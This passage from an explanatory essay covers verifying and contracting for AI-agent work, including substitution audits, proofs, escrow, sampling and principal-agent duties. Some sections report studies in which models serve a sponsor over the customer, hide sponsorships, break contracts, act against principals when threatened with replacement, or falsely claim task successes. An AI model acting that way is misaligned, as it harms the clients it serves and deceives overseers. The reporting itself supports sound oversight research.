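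*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick a number from a list. Different models favour different answers. The researchers ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with those from a trusted source. For the four models they examined most closely, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost less than five cents.

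Partial substitution remains harder to detect. In simulations where a provider used a substitute model for 15% of requests, Fang and colleagues' method detected it 95% of the time, but the provider chose those requests at random. A real provider might recognise the test questions and answer them with the advertised model, which Fang and colleagues do not claim to be able to prevent. Miao and colleagues found that harmless changes, such as a different system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model), can also set off an alarm. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish such changes from partial substitution. A change of settings shifts all of a model's answers a little, while partial substitution produces a few answers that look very odd for the advertised model.

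All these tests need direct access to the model, and the invoice company receives only a ledger. To run them, the company would need a contract that lets it send its own questions through the same connection the operator's agent uses. Even then, the operator could use a different connection for the invoices.

### Proving which computation ran

Cryptographic proofs can provide firmer evidence. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a given reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file that ties it to one set of model parameters without revealing them. It then sends a proof with each reply, and the client's software checks the proof against the commitment. The client doesn't need a copy of the model or a specialised chip.

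The drawback is how much computing the proofs require. When Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, producing the proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally. One chip handled about 110 tokens per second, so proving 10,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take it about 26 hours and generate 188 gigabytes of proofs. The company would more likely wait until it had all the replies and then demand proofs for a few that the operator could not have predicted.

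*Sable* (2026) proves the same kind of statement, but each proof reveals a little about the model. After about 20,000 proofs, an observer could reconstruct the parameters, so Sable suits only models that are already public. FlashProve hides the parameters, but its developers do not promise that their paper, their machine-checked protocol and the program people run all agree, so somebody still has to compare the three.

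Secure hardware requires far less extra computation. Some processors can run software in an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot tamper with. The chip measures the software and the model loaded there, then signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built in. A client compares the signed measurement with the one it expects. Cai and colleagues found that running a small model this way reduced its rate of output by less than 3% when it handled 64 simultaneous requests.

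The client then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and the provider has to own suitable machines and agree to use them. Someone must also publish the correct measurement for each model. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have the necessary features. It adds that providers have their own reason to adopt verifiable methods, since these would expose insiders who tamper with a model.

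Neither cryptography nor secure hardware shows that the operator computed the right thing. The operator could run the promised model on last year's invoices and prove that it had run that model. It could also add an instruction to accept every price difference, or discard the model's warnings before posting the entries. A proof can include the exact input, but someone has to compare that input with the contract to find the wrong invoices or the extra instruction. If the right model received the right documents and misread a total, the proof would certify only that the model produced the wrong total.

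### Holding the money until the checks are over

Checking the work matters more if payment still depends on the result. A client that pays in advance may struggle to get a refund, and an agent that delivers first may struggle to get paid. Escrow addresses both problems because neither side holds the money in the meantime. The contract also has to state what happens if the client doesn't respond, or the client could keep the work and block the payment.

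For the invoice job, settlement could work like this:

1. The company puts its $5,000 into escrow, and the operator adds a bond of $3,000.
2. When the operator delivers the ledger, a challenge period of 14 days begins.
3. If the company does not object in that time, the operator receives the $5,000 and gets its bond back.
4. If the company objects, it names the term that the operator broke, submits evidence and deposits $500.
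5. An adjudicator named in the contract decides. If the company wins, it recovers its payment and deposit and receives the bond. If the operator wins, it receives the payment, its bond and the company's $500.

The size of the bond depends on how tempting and how risky it is to cheat. Suppose the operator could save $2,000 by using a cheap model, and the company would discover and prove this 25% of the time. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

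chance of being caught × (payment + bond) ≥ saving from cheating

With these figures, 0.25 × ($5,000 + bond) must be at least $2,000, so the bond must be at least $3,000. If better evidence raised the chance of being caught to 40%, the risk of losing the $5,000 payment would be enough, and the operator would need no bond. Cheaper ways of detecting substitution therefore also help small operators that cannot spare $3,000.

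The company's deposit discourages false complaints. If the adjudicator wrongly sides with the company in 5% of cases, the company would win an average of $400 from a baseless objection (5% of $8,000) but lose an average of $475 (95% of the $500 deposit), so it would do slightly better to be honest. With a less accurate adjudicator, the deposit would have to be larger.

A program can decide whether 199 of 200 test invoices are correct. A dispute over whether a write-off was reasonable needs a person, or an AI judge whose decisions either side can appeal to a person. Evidence that a provider substituted a different model needs particular care. Miao and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag an honest provider about 5% of the time, which is low enough to justify investigating but too high to justify seizing a bond. Two independent tests would both flag an honest provider only 0.25% of the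 time. But repeating the test does not help if a harmless change of settings caused the result, so the operator should have a chance to explain it.

The challenge period has to be long enough for errors to appear. If suppliers send statements once a month, a missed payment may not be discovered within 14 days. A longer period would delay the operator's payment. As a compromise, the contract could release $4,000 after 14 days and hold the remaining $1,000 and the bond until day 45.

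Escrow and the bond cover at most $8,000. If a bad entry leads the company to pay a supplier $20,000 twice, the company has to rely on the operator's promise to repay the rest, and on the operator having the money.

### When the agent hires another agent

The invoice contract allows the operator to subcontract the reading of scans. The company has a contract with the operator, and the operator has one with the scanning firm, but the company has no agreement with the scanning firm.

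A can check the ledger that B delivers, but this reveals little about C. Suppose C misreads 1% of the scans and B catches four out of five of these errors. The ledger then has a 0.2% error rate and passes the test of 200 invoices about 94% of the time. A cannot tell whether C is accurate or B is careful. If B gets busy and stops checking, the error rate rises to 1% and the chance of passing falls to 40%, even though C has not changed. A can learn more about C by mixing invoices with known answers into the batch and asking for C's raw records as well as the corrected ones.

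For the rest, A depends on signed statements from B and C. B should state who C is, which invoices it sent to C, what limits it placed on C's use of the data, and what checks it ran on C's work. C should state what it received and returned, so that B cannot invent or alter C's results unnoticed. B's statement could still be false, but B would then find it harder to blame a misunderstanding.

The goal can also change as it passes down the chain. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions a subordinate follows without question. Current AI systems tend to comply with any request that does not trigger a safety rule, so each agent in a chain may pass on a small misunderstanding without noticing. Suppose A asks for a list of every invoice without a match, and B tells C to skip pages it cannot read. C obeys, so the skipped invoices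 never reach B and A's list is incomplete. B can prevent this by giving C the relevant part of A's specification, including the rule that every invoice must be accounted for.

Who can step in when something goes wrong depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can stop or correct any of them. If several organisations share a platform, each depends on the platform's rules to deal with the others' agents. On the open internet, there may be no authority over all of them. The invoice company is safest if B and C work on a platform that lets the company suspend C's access to the scans without waiting for B.

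An AI agent cannot pay damages, so every contract in the chain needs a person or company that will. Under the invoice contract, B answers to A for C's mistakes, up to $20,000. B can try to recover the money from C, but only on the terms of B's contract with C. Suppose C misreads an invoice, B misses the error, and A pays a supplier $12,000 that it does not owe and cannot get back. A claims $12,000 from B. If C limited its liability to $500, B bears the other $11,500. If B has no assets beyond its $3,000 bond, A recovers $3,000 and loses $9,000, even though B agreed to repay the full amount.

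A can guard against this by requiring B to carry insurance, or by having C promise repayment to A directly. Tomašev and colleagues also call for "liability firebreaks" before irreversible steps. In the invoice job, a firebreak could require B, before it posts an entry that will trigger a payment, either to accept full responsibility for everything C has done or to stop and ask A.

The settlement dates also have to be coordinated. If B's challenge period with C ends after seven days and A's with B ends after 14, B may already have paid C when A discovers that the scans were misread. B should hold C's payment until A's challenge period ends, or collect a bond from C that lasts until then.

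## How much checking is worth paying for?

Checking all 10,000 entries at 80 cents each would cost the invoice company $8,000, as much as doing the work. So the company has to decide how many entries to check, and which ones.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose 2% of the 10,000 entries are wrong. The chance that 150 entries picked at random are all correct is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. A random sample of 150, which costs $120 to check, therefore contains at least one error about 95% of the time.

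The company would need about the same sample for a ledger of a million entries, because the sample size depends on the share of wrong entries and hardly at all on the size of the ledger. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing AI providers, relies on this. In its example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check detects only 1% of dishonest answers. An auditor who examines about 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of catching the provider, even if the provider handles billions of requests.

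Finding an error is easier than measuring the error rate. If the company finds three errors in its sample of 150 entries, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5.7%. But an operator that met the agreed limit of 0.5% would produce three or more errors in a sample of that size only about 4% of the time, so the company has good reason to check further or send the ledger back.

A small sample usually misses rare errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, the company would have to check about 1,500 entries for a 95% chance of finding one. A single fraudulent invoice among the 10,000 has only a 1.5% chance of being in a sample of 150. If that invoice could be for $200,000, the company should check every large payment and sample the rest.

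### Which entries to check

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for individual entries. Checking one pays if

chance of an error > chance of an error after checking + cost of checking / loss from an error

Suppose an error costs the company $50, a check costs $0.80, and a checked entry still has a 0.2% chance of being wrong. A check is then worth paying for if the entry's chance of being wrong is above 0.2% + $0.80/$50 = 1.8%. Plain invoices, with a 0.5% error rate, fall below that threshold, and foreign-currency invoices, with a 5% error rate, are above it. For a change of bank details, where a mistake might cost $5,000, the threshold drops to about 0.2%.

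To use the rule, the company has to know which entries are likely to be wrong. It can ask the agent to state its confidence in each one. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of financial document work and measured how much of the output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors below 1%. When the models gave only answers, the reviewer had no basis for skipping anything and had to read all of the output. When they also cited their sources and stated their confidence, the reviewer had to read 49%, although the errors exceeded the limit in three of 20 cases. Having each model check its own work reduced this to 44%, but the errors exceeded the limit in four cases and the work took 2.3 times as long as giving only answers. On summaries of long filings, the confidence scores were little better than guesses.

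An operator could also inflate its agent's confidence to avoid checks. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works even if it does. The company checks every entry whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random sample of the others, say 5%. An error in a random check raises the threshold sharply, because it represents about 20 errors among the confident entries. An error below the threshold lowers it slightly. If the company wants no more than 10% of errors to go undetected, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward one.

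Over a long run, the share of errors that escape settles near 10% however poor the confidence scores are, though the company has to check more when they are poor. The method assumes that the checker recognises every error it looks at. The guarantee is also loose when there are few errors. With 200 errors in the ledger, the formula may allow the share to miss its target by 15 percentage points.

### How much inspection deters cheating

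An honest mistake is equally likely whether or not the operator expects an inspection, but the decision to cheat depends on the risk. As with the operator's bond, the expected loss has to be at least as large as the gain, but the chance of being caught now has two parts:

chance of inspection × chance that inspection catches it × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose the operator can save $4 on a disputed invoice by guessing instead of reading the correspondence, and loses $40 if the company finds out. To cancel the gain from guessing, the company has to inspect 10% of disputes if inspection always reveals a guess, or about 17% if it catches only 60% of guesses. The company has to choose which disputes to inspect at random, after the operator has delivered the work, so that the operator cannot predict them.

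Large-scale cheating is easier to deter than occasional cheating. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a proposal for auditing firms that train models for clients, considers an auditor who examines ten of 200 records. If the firm falsified one record, the auditor has a 5% chance of finding it, and the firm's loss from being caught must exceed 19 times its gain from cheating to deter it. If the firm falsified ten, the auditor has about a 41% chance of finding at least one, and a loss of 1.45 times the gain is enough.

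When an audit is unlikely to detect cheating, the penalty needed to deter it becomes unrealistically large. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes checking random parts of a model's calculation. In one of its settings, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of catching a single false step. The penalty would then have to be about 54 times the gain from cheating if the client audited every job, and 537 times if it audited one in ten. The invoice operator has at most $8,000 at stake in its payment and bond, so if the company audited one job in ten, it could not deter cheating that gained the operator more than about $15.

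A little inspection may work about as well as a lot when cheating is easy to recognise. In the simulated game in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), AI agents submitted reports with several claims that an auditor could check. Checking one claim at random led to about as few bad approvals as checking four, which the paper attributes to deterrence.

But the threat of inspection has to remain credible. Once the operator stops cheating, inspections find nothing, and the company is tempted to save money by ending them. An operator that expects this may cheat after all. The company can commit itself by paying an outside auditor in advance to inspect a fixed share.

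### Contracts that inspect after a first signal

The company can often do better than inspecting at random, because it learns something about the work for free. A three-line answer to a complicated dispute, for example, might deserve a closer look. The adaptive contracts that Saig and colleagues proposed in March 2026 use such signals. The principal sees a cheap first signal, then follows a preset rule to decide whether to pay for an inspection. The contract lists a payment for each signal that doesn't lead to an inspection and for each inspection result. The agent knows the rule and the payments before it chooses how good a model to run.

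An inspection can cost as much as the task's net gain. In an example from the paper, good work costs the agent $1 and is worth $2 to the principal, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The first signal is the same for good and bad work, but a $1 inspection shows for certain which kind the agent did.

If the principal never inspects, the agent gets the same payment for good and bad work, so it has no reason to do good work. If the principal inspects, it spends $1 on the inspection and has to pay the agent $1 for good work, which uses up the full $2 that the work is worth to it. The principal gains nothing in either case, although good work would create $1 of value if the two could trust each other.

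### Rare inspections and enormous rewards

Random inspection seems to solve this problem. The principal could inspect half the time and pay $2 whenever it finds good work, but nothing when it does not inspect. The agent would still receive $1 on average for good work, and the average inspection cost would halve. Making inspections rarer and rewards larger improves the result further:

| Chance of inspection | Reward if inspection finds good work | Average reward | Average inspection cost | Principal keeps |
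|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $1 | $1.00 | $0 |
| 50% | $2 | $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 10% | $10 | $1 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 1% | $100 | $1 | $0.01 | $0.99 |

No contract in this series is best, because the principal always gains by inspecting less often and promising a larger reward. At one inspection in 1,000 tasks, the reward is $1,000, and an agent that does 1,000 tasks well has a 37% chance of earning nothing. Any agent that dislikes risk would refuse, and many principals could not afford the reward. The principal would also have a strong reason to cheat, because skipping an inspection saves it both the cost of inspecting and the reward.

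Saig and colleagues prove that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions. The first is that the principal cannot commit to a probability of inspection. The agent then believes that inspections will be random only if the principal expects to spend the same whether or not it inspects, so the payment without an inspection must exceed the average payment after one by the cost of inspecting. The second restriction is that an inspection can never raise the payment. The principal pays the full price by default and reduces it if an inspection finds a fault, as in many ordinary service contracts.

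In the $2 example, both restrictions bring the principal's gain back to zero. If an inspection cannot raise the payment and the principal inspects half the time, it has to pay $2 for good work whether it inspects or not. The cost of inspections brings its average spending to $2.50 for work worth $2. Random inspection can still save money under these restrictions in other examples. In one with three possible actions, it reduced the total cost of getting good work by 3% to 4% compared with the best fixed rule.

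### Two case studies with old models

The first case study used 805 questions, with answers from three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. An inspection, in which people compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, cost an estimated 30 cents. An answer that won the comparison was worth $2 to the client.

Under the best contract, the client paid 3 cents for each long answer without inspecting it. The client inspected every short answer and paid 47 cents if it won. These terms made GPT-4o the provider's most profitable choice. Only 11% of GPT-4o's answers were short, so inspection cost about 3 cents per question on average. The client gained $1.00 per question, 14% more than with the best non-adaptive contract. Without selective inspection, the client was better off accepting GPT-4o mini, whose answers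 were worth 88 cents on average.

The 14% depends on the sample of questions. When the researchers resampled them, the adaptive contract was better in about 90% of runs, and its advantage in those runs ranged from 1.5% to 21%. The calculation also assumes that the provider chooses only which model to use. With 47 cents at stake for a short answer and 3 cents for a long one, a real provider would be tempted to shorten everything, and the client would have to inspect far more. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that providers can manipulate the length of an answer.

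The second case study used six models' results at fixing software bugs. The client always wanted GPT-5, which did best, fixing 65% of the bugs. The client first saw the results of two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best rule was to run the other eight if both of the first two passed. As tests became more expensive, the best rule was to run the eight only if both had failed, and eventually never to run them. GPT-5 would pass both tests about 42% of the time and fail both about 12% of the time, so the second rule requires the extra tests far less often.

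The researchers simulated these tests from each model's overall success rate, and no provider worked under either contract. All the models are now old, so the payments are a poor guide to current prices. A client could still use the method, but would have to measure how today's models differ on its own tasks.

### Small differences in checking ability

A company may also leave the decision about checking to an employee, who is then the company's agent and the AI system's principal. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models such an employee mathematically. The employee can do a task by hand, give it to the AI system without checking the result, or give it to the system and check. The choice depends on the employee's own effort and stake in success, but the company has a larger stake and bears less of the effort.

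In the paper's main numerical example, the employee gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI system gets 65% right. Suppose a task takes the employee one unit of effort and success is worth 14 units more than failure. If checking with full effort would catch 41.2% of the system's errors, the employee does everything by hand, but at 41.9% the employee delegates everything and spends about three quarters of the maximum effort on checking. In the model, each delegated task brings the same gain or loss, so the employee does best by delegating all tasks or none.

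Larger differences in checking ability have larger effects on quality. Employees who need slightly more than 1.4 units of effort to do a task by hand find delegation attractive even without checking. If such an employee could catch only 17% of errors, they delegate without checking and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%, whereas an employee who could catch 67% does check, and the success rate rises to about 81%.

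A better AI system can therefore make the work worse. Suppose the system's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. An employee who is poor at checking, and who used to do the tasks by hand at a cost of one unit each, now prefers to delegate them unchecked. The company gets 70% of tasks right instead of the 75% the employee got right by hand, even though the employee chose rationally. If the company can observe checking, it can pay for it directly, which leads more employees in the model to check.

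Nobody has tested these predictions on a workforce. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 cases, but only to illustrate how to estimate its parameters. The sudden switch also depends on what the model assumes about costs. When the researchers added a cost that rose ever faster with the share of work delegated, some employees in the model delegated only part of their work.

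An experiment with AI reviewers did find a sudden switch from checking nothing to checking everything. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs with nine figures each. The instructions said that checking a figure took three minutes and that an error that reached the client lost ten hours. Checking all nine figures was therefore worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked either every figure or none. When the known share of briefs with an error was 2%, it checked nothing in about three quarters of cases, and at 10% or more it always checked everything.

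The reviewer also relied on the error rate it was given. When 30% of the briefs contained an error but the instructions said 3%, errors remained in 22.5% of the briefs. None remained when the reviewer knew the true rate. Adding a warning that such claims were unverified did not help, because the reviewer often repeated the warning and then checked nothing. An invoice company that uses an AI reviewer should therefore give it an error rate from the company's own sample, not the one the operator advertises.

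### When delegating costs more than it saves

In another part of Lijo's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote briefs and Sonnet checked them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone and took 3.2 times as long. Neither method let an error through.

Tomašev and colleagues call the combined cost of arranging and checking delegated work the delegation overhead. Short, predictable tasks with little at stake may fall below what they call a "complexity floor" and are then better done directly. If a task is critical enough, a human expert may be cheaper than an AI agent once the cost of checking the agent is included.

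Professional work can take a long time to check even when a draft takes only minutes to produce. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with experts on tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 wrote a draft in about four and a half minutes. Its drafts beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviewed every draft and redid from scratch those that weren't better, the average task would take about 360 minutes, only 11% less than without the model. Newer models write better drafts, but an expert who still spent 109 minutes on each review could work at most 3.7 times as fast as before.

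*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling rapidly while the cost of verifying it is rising, partly because experts are scarce. This pushes companies to use work that nobody has checked. Cheaper AI work makes delegation more attractive, but it does not reduce the losses an error causes.

The invoice company can estimate in advance whether delegating will save money. Its own staff cost 80 cents an invoice and the operator charges 50, a saving of 30 cents. If the operator makes one more error per 1,000 invoices than the staff would, and each error costs $50, the saving falls to 25 cents. If the company also spends $1,380 on writing the specification, vetting candidates and negotiating, and $120 on checking a sample, it needs 6,000 invoices to break even. It would save $1,000 on 10,000 invoices and lose $1,000 on 2,000.

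A smaller company could still benefit from a lasting arrangement. If it handled 1,000 invoices a month and paid $120 for a new sample each month, it would save $130 a month and recover the $1,380 in the eleventh month. If the operator changed its model before then, the company would have to pay for some of the vetting again.

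## How far do lessons from hiring people carry over to AI agents?

The invoice company could sign the same contract with a human bookkeeping firm as with the operator of an AI agent, but much of what keeps a human bookkeeper careful is not in the contract. She wants to keep her job, she may hope for a better one, and a client can sue her. When the agent is software, the company has to find out what, if anything, replaces these pressures and which person or business is accountable for the agent.

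| | What disciplines a human agent | What an AI agent has | Who stands behind the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Wants that an employer can guess and appeal to | Tendencies from training, plus instructions from several parties | The provider that trained the model and the operator that instructs it |
| Response to pay | More money for better work | No use for money, though it may follow payoffs that its instructions describe | The operator, which keeps the fee |
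| Something to lose | Wages, savings and a career | Nothing of its own | The operator, through its bond, income and good name |
| Lasting identity | One history that follows her between jobs | A name that may outlast the model behind it | The operator, if the contract names it |
| Copying | She can do only one job at a time | Any number of identical copies | The operator, which decides how many to run |
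| Legal duties | A court can make her pay | Nobody can sue it | A person or company that a court can reach |
| Shared failures | Colleagues tend to make different mistakes | Copies may all make the same one | The provider, which can correct the model for everyone |

### Serving two principals

An employer who knows that a salesperson wants the commission can predict much of the salesperson's behavior. With an AI agent, it is harder to tell whose interests compete with the user's. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers that may influence an agent without the user noticing.

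In an early experiment, *Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) tested what a language model does when two principals want different things. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as a shopping assistant that was supposed to serve the customer's best interests but also represented a company. In one version the company was Shell, and the instructions described the assistant as committed to Shell's profits and sceptical about climate change. The customer had $50,000 and preferred an electric car. The assistant could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol Porsche for $50,000, and had to explain its choice. The experiment varied who would see the explanation: Shell, the customer, both or neither.

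GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 97% of trials. GPT-3.5 bought it in 62% to 77% of trials, depending on the other settings, when Shell would see the explanation, but nearly always bought the Tesla when Shell would not. Whether the customer would see the explanation made little difference.

An employee with two bosses might also try to please the one who is watching, but the assistant gained nothing from either choice. The instructions described Shell's values at much greater length than the customer's wishes, so GPT-4 may have given more weight to the longer description. Both models are now old, but because the experiment involved no payments or penalties, it shows that an AI agent can act against a client without having any interest of its own.

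Commercial instructions can have the same effect. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites a test of 23 models. Most of them recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The invoice company can guard against this by asking to see the operator's standing instructions and requiring the operator to disclose any commissions.

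### Do language models respond to pay?

Language models often make choices like those of the people in economics textbooks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which their decisions about risk and time were consistent with maximising expected utility, the standard economic account of rational choice. It points out that the models' training data included such textbooks, and warns that even if AI agents are maximising something, nobody can be sure what it is.

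*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) measured whether models make an effort that lowers their own reward and mainly benefits a teammate. Two AI agents each choose among options with known values. One of the options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a reward for its own task. A bookkeeper faces a similar choice if she could spend an hour checking a colleague's figures but the colleague would get most of the credit.

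In one experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that helping always made the team succeed. The agent earned 0.35 points if it did its own task. If it helped, it paid a fee k and received a share α of a team reward worth one point. Helping therefore paid for the agent only if

α ≥ 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, the agent needs at least 45% of the team reward to break even, but the team as a whole gains 0.55 points whatever the agent's share.

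GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely. It never helped when helping would leave it 0.05 points worse off, helped 69% of the time when it would break even, and always helped when it would gain 0.05 points. Nemotron-3 Ultra switched almost as sharply. But across all decisions where helping meant a private loss, Claude Opus 4.8 still helped 46% of the time and Fable 5 98%. Both models had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the partner safe.

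This generosity depended on the setting. When both agents acted freely, Fable 5 helped 56% of the time with no fee and 6% of the time with a fee of 0.15. Its teams did not succeed at any fee. A principal therefore cannot count on a model being selfish or generous, and has to test it in the role it will play.

Points in a game may also be a poor guide to how a model responds to a bonus for real work. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports 240 runs in which two models did personal-assistant tasks. Mentioning incentives in the instructions had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). A program that adjusted the resources for each task, such as the strength of the model and its thinking time, raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

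The paper treats resources as an incentive if they depend on the agent's record and affect its decisions. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that a stronger model with more time does better work, even if nobody calls the extra resources a reward. The extra spending is also hard to justify for ordinary tasks. Since success cannot exceed 100%, paying 4.8 times as much buys more successes per dollar only if the cheaper setting succeeds less than 1/4.8, or 21%, of the time. If the cheaper setting already succeeds 60% of the time, the extra spending makes sense only where failures are expensive.

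The two results are compatible if a model treats a stated payoff as part of its task. In Malenfant's game, earning points was the task. An agent told to enter invoices correctly already has its goal, so the promise of $50 adds nothing, though the $50 may matter to its operator. Phelps notes in *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* that the rewards and penalties in blockchain markets for AI services mostly fall on the operator or designer. Phelps suggests that operators could also instruct agents to maximise their own rewards. This might make the agents respond to pay, but it would also give them the self-interest that makes human agents hard to manage.

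### Trust and enforceable contracts

Employers also rely on trust, because they can rarely enforce every part of an agreement. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) treat trust and contract enforcement as complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present. Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) studied the choice between trust and enforceable incentives for language models in *The AI Agent's Dilemma*. Other experiments suggest that a principal should be slow to rely on trust alone.

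One lesson from hiring people concerns hold-ups, where one side exploits the other's investment. As a remedy, economists have proposed option contracts, which give one party the right to trade later at a price agreed now. In an experiment with people, such an option raised investment even though the parties could renegotiate it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that the option did not protect investment when two AI agents played a simplified version of the experiment once. People may hesitate to reopen a price they regard as fair, whereas these agents were instructed to maximise profit.

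*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that AI agents broke the contracts they had negotiated when it was convenient. They also got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made gradual concessions. The paper concludes that AI agents will need institutional incentives to keep their contracts, partly because their principals may profit from a breach and encourage it. The invoice company should therefore get the operator's signature on anything the operator's agent promises, and make sure it can enforce the promise against the operator.

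### Careers and continued identity

A human agent may also work hard to impress future employers. If a young bookkeeper does careful work this year, she can expect better offers next year. Economists call this motive career concerns, and it can produce effort that no contract pays for. But Chen notes in *The Economics of Crowdsourcing* that it is absent from online markets that split work into small separate tasks, so principals there already have to manage without it.

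An AI agent has no future job prospects to motivate it. Its operator may want more clients, but can escape a bad reputation by replacing the model or starting again under a new name. As a substitute for career concerns, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes giving a personal agent a continuing identity, with memories, a rank and permissions it could lose. The paper uses a discount factor δ, as in bargaining theory, to represent how much the agent values the next task relative to the current one.

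Suppose careful work costs an agent $4 a task and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The principal checks half of the tasks and pays $10 for each success it confirms. The agent's average profit per task is

careful work: 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 − $4 = $0.50

careless work: 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 − $1 = $2

Carelessness pays better on a single task. But if it ends the relationship, the agent earns $2 once instead of $0.50 on every task. According to the paper's formula, careful work pays better if

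δ ≥ ($2 − $0.50) / $2 = 0.75

The formula assumes that the principal always detects carelessness. In this example, though, a careless agent fails a check on only 20% of tasks, and a careful one fails on 5% through bad luck. If the principal ends the relationship after any failed check, no δ below 1 is high enough to make careful work worthwhile for the agent.

The evidence for continued identity comes only from a simulation in which the agent was programmed to value its future. Nobody has shown that a real language model would work harder to keep its rank. Compared with an agent that had only fixed instructions, the full system raised the value produced per unit of resources from 7.1 to 16.7 and cut the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 12%. But the full system also chose the model for each task and checked the results, so continued identity explains only part of the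 gain.

It could also be dangerous to give an agent something to lose. Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models from several developers acted against their principals, and the threat of replacement was one of the triggers. The threat of dismissal may instead make a human bookkeeper more careful. Reducing an agent's permissions after an error is safer, because it limits the damage from the next error whether or not the agent cares about its rank.

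### Copies and shared failures

In the other half of Phelps and Ranson's experiment, the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film but would settle for a romantic comedy. The assistant rented the comedy every time, regardless of which of the two models was used or who would see the explanation. Most people would approve of this choice, but the result also shows that another copy of the same model may not provide a second opinion.

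Such uniformity can make large failures more likely. Suppose a company divides its 10,000 invoices among 50 bookkeepers, each of whom has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule and getting all 200 of their invoices wrong. If the misunderstandings are independent, on average one bookkeeper misunderstands the rule and 200 invoices are wrong. The chance that more than five bookkeepers misunderstand it is below 0.1%. Now suppose the company instead uses 50 copies of an AI agent that either all understand the rule or all misunderstand it, again with a 2% chance of misunderstanding. The average is still 200 wrong invoices, but there is a 2% chance that all 10,000 are wrong.

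Real copies fall between these extremes, because a model may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Starting a new model on small, fully checked batches limits the damage, provided those batches include every type of invoice.

Copying also has advantages for the principal. A firm with human staff may send its best bookkeeper to the trial and a trainee to do the job, but with AI agents the principal can learn about every copy by trying one, provided the operator keeps the same model and settings. Replacing one copy with another achieves nothing, but when someone finds a mistake, the operator can correct the instructions for every copy at once.

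### An agent's duties in law

In the United States, judges developed most of the law on agents case by case. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006, summarises it. It is not a statute, but courts widely treat it as authoritative. An agency relationship begins when one person asks another to act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees. The agent then has several duties, of which three matter most here:

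- Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. Suppose a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000. The agent may not keep the $1,000.
- Obedience requires the agent to follow lawful instructions and stay within its authority, which includes whatever the principal's instructions reasonably imply. An agent told to send a document overnight may choose the courier, but one that spends $150 against a limit of $100 may have to pay the extra $50.
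- Candour requires the agent to tell the principal about facts that the principal would want to know.

The widget and courier examples come from Riedl and Desai's *AI Agents and the Law*, which argues that these duties should guide the design of AI agents. Developers already know well that no set of instructions covers everything, and implied authority addresses that problem. Training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless may still not make it loyal to the user. In the paper's example, an agent finds an item at $425 but buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user may never learn of the lower price.

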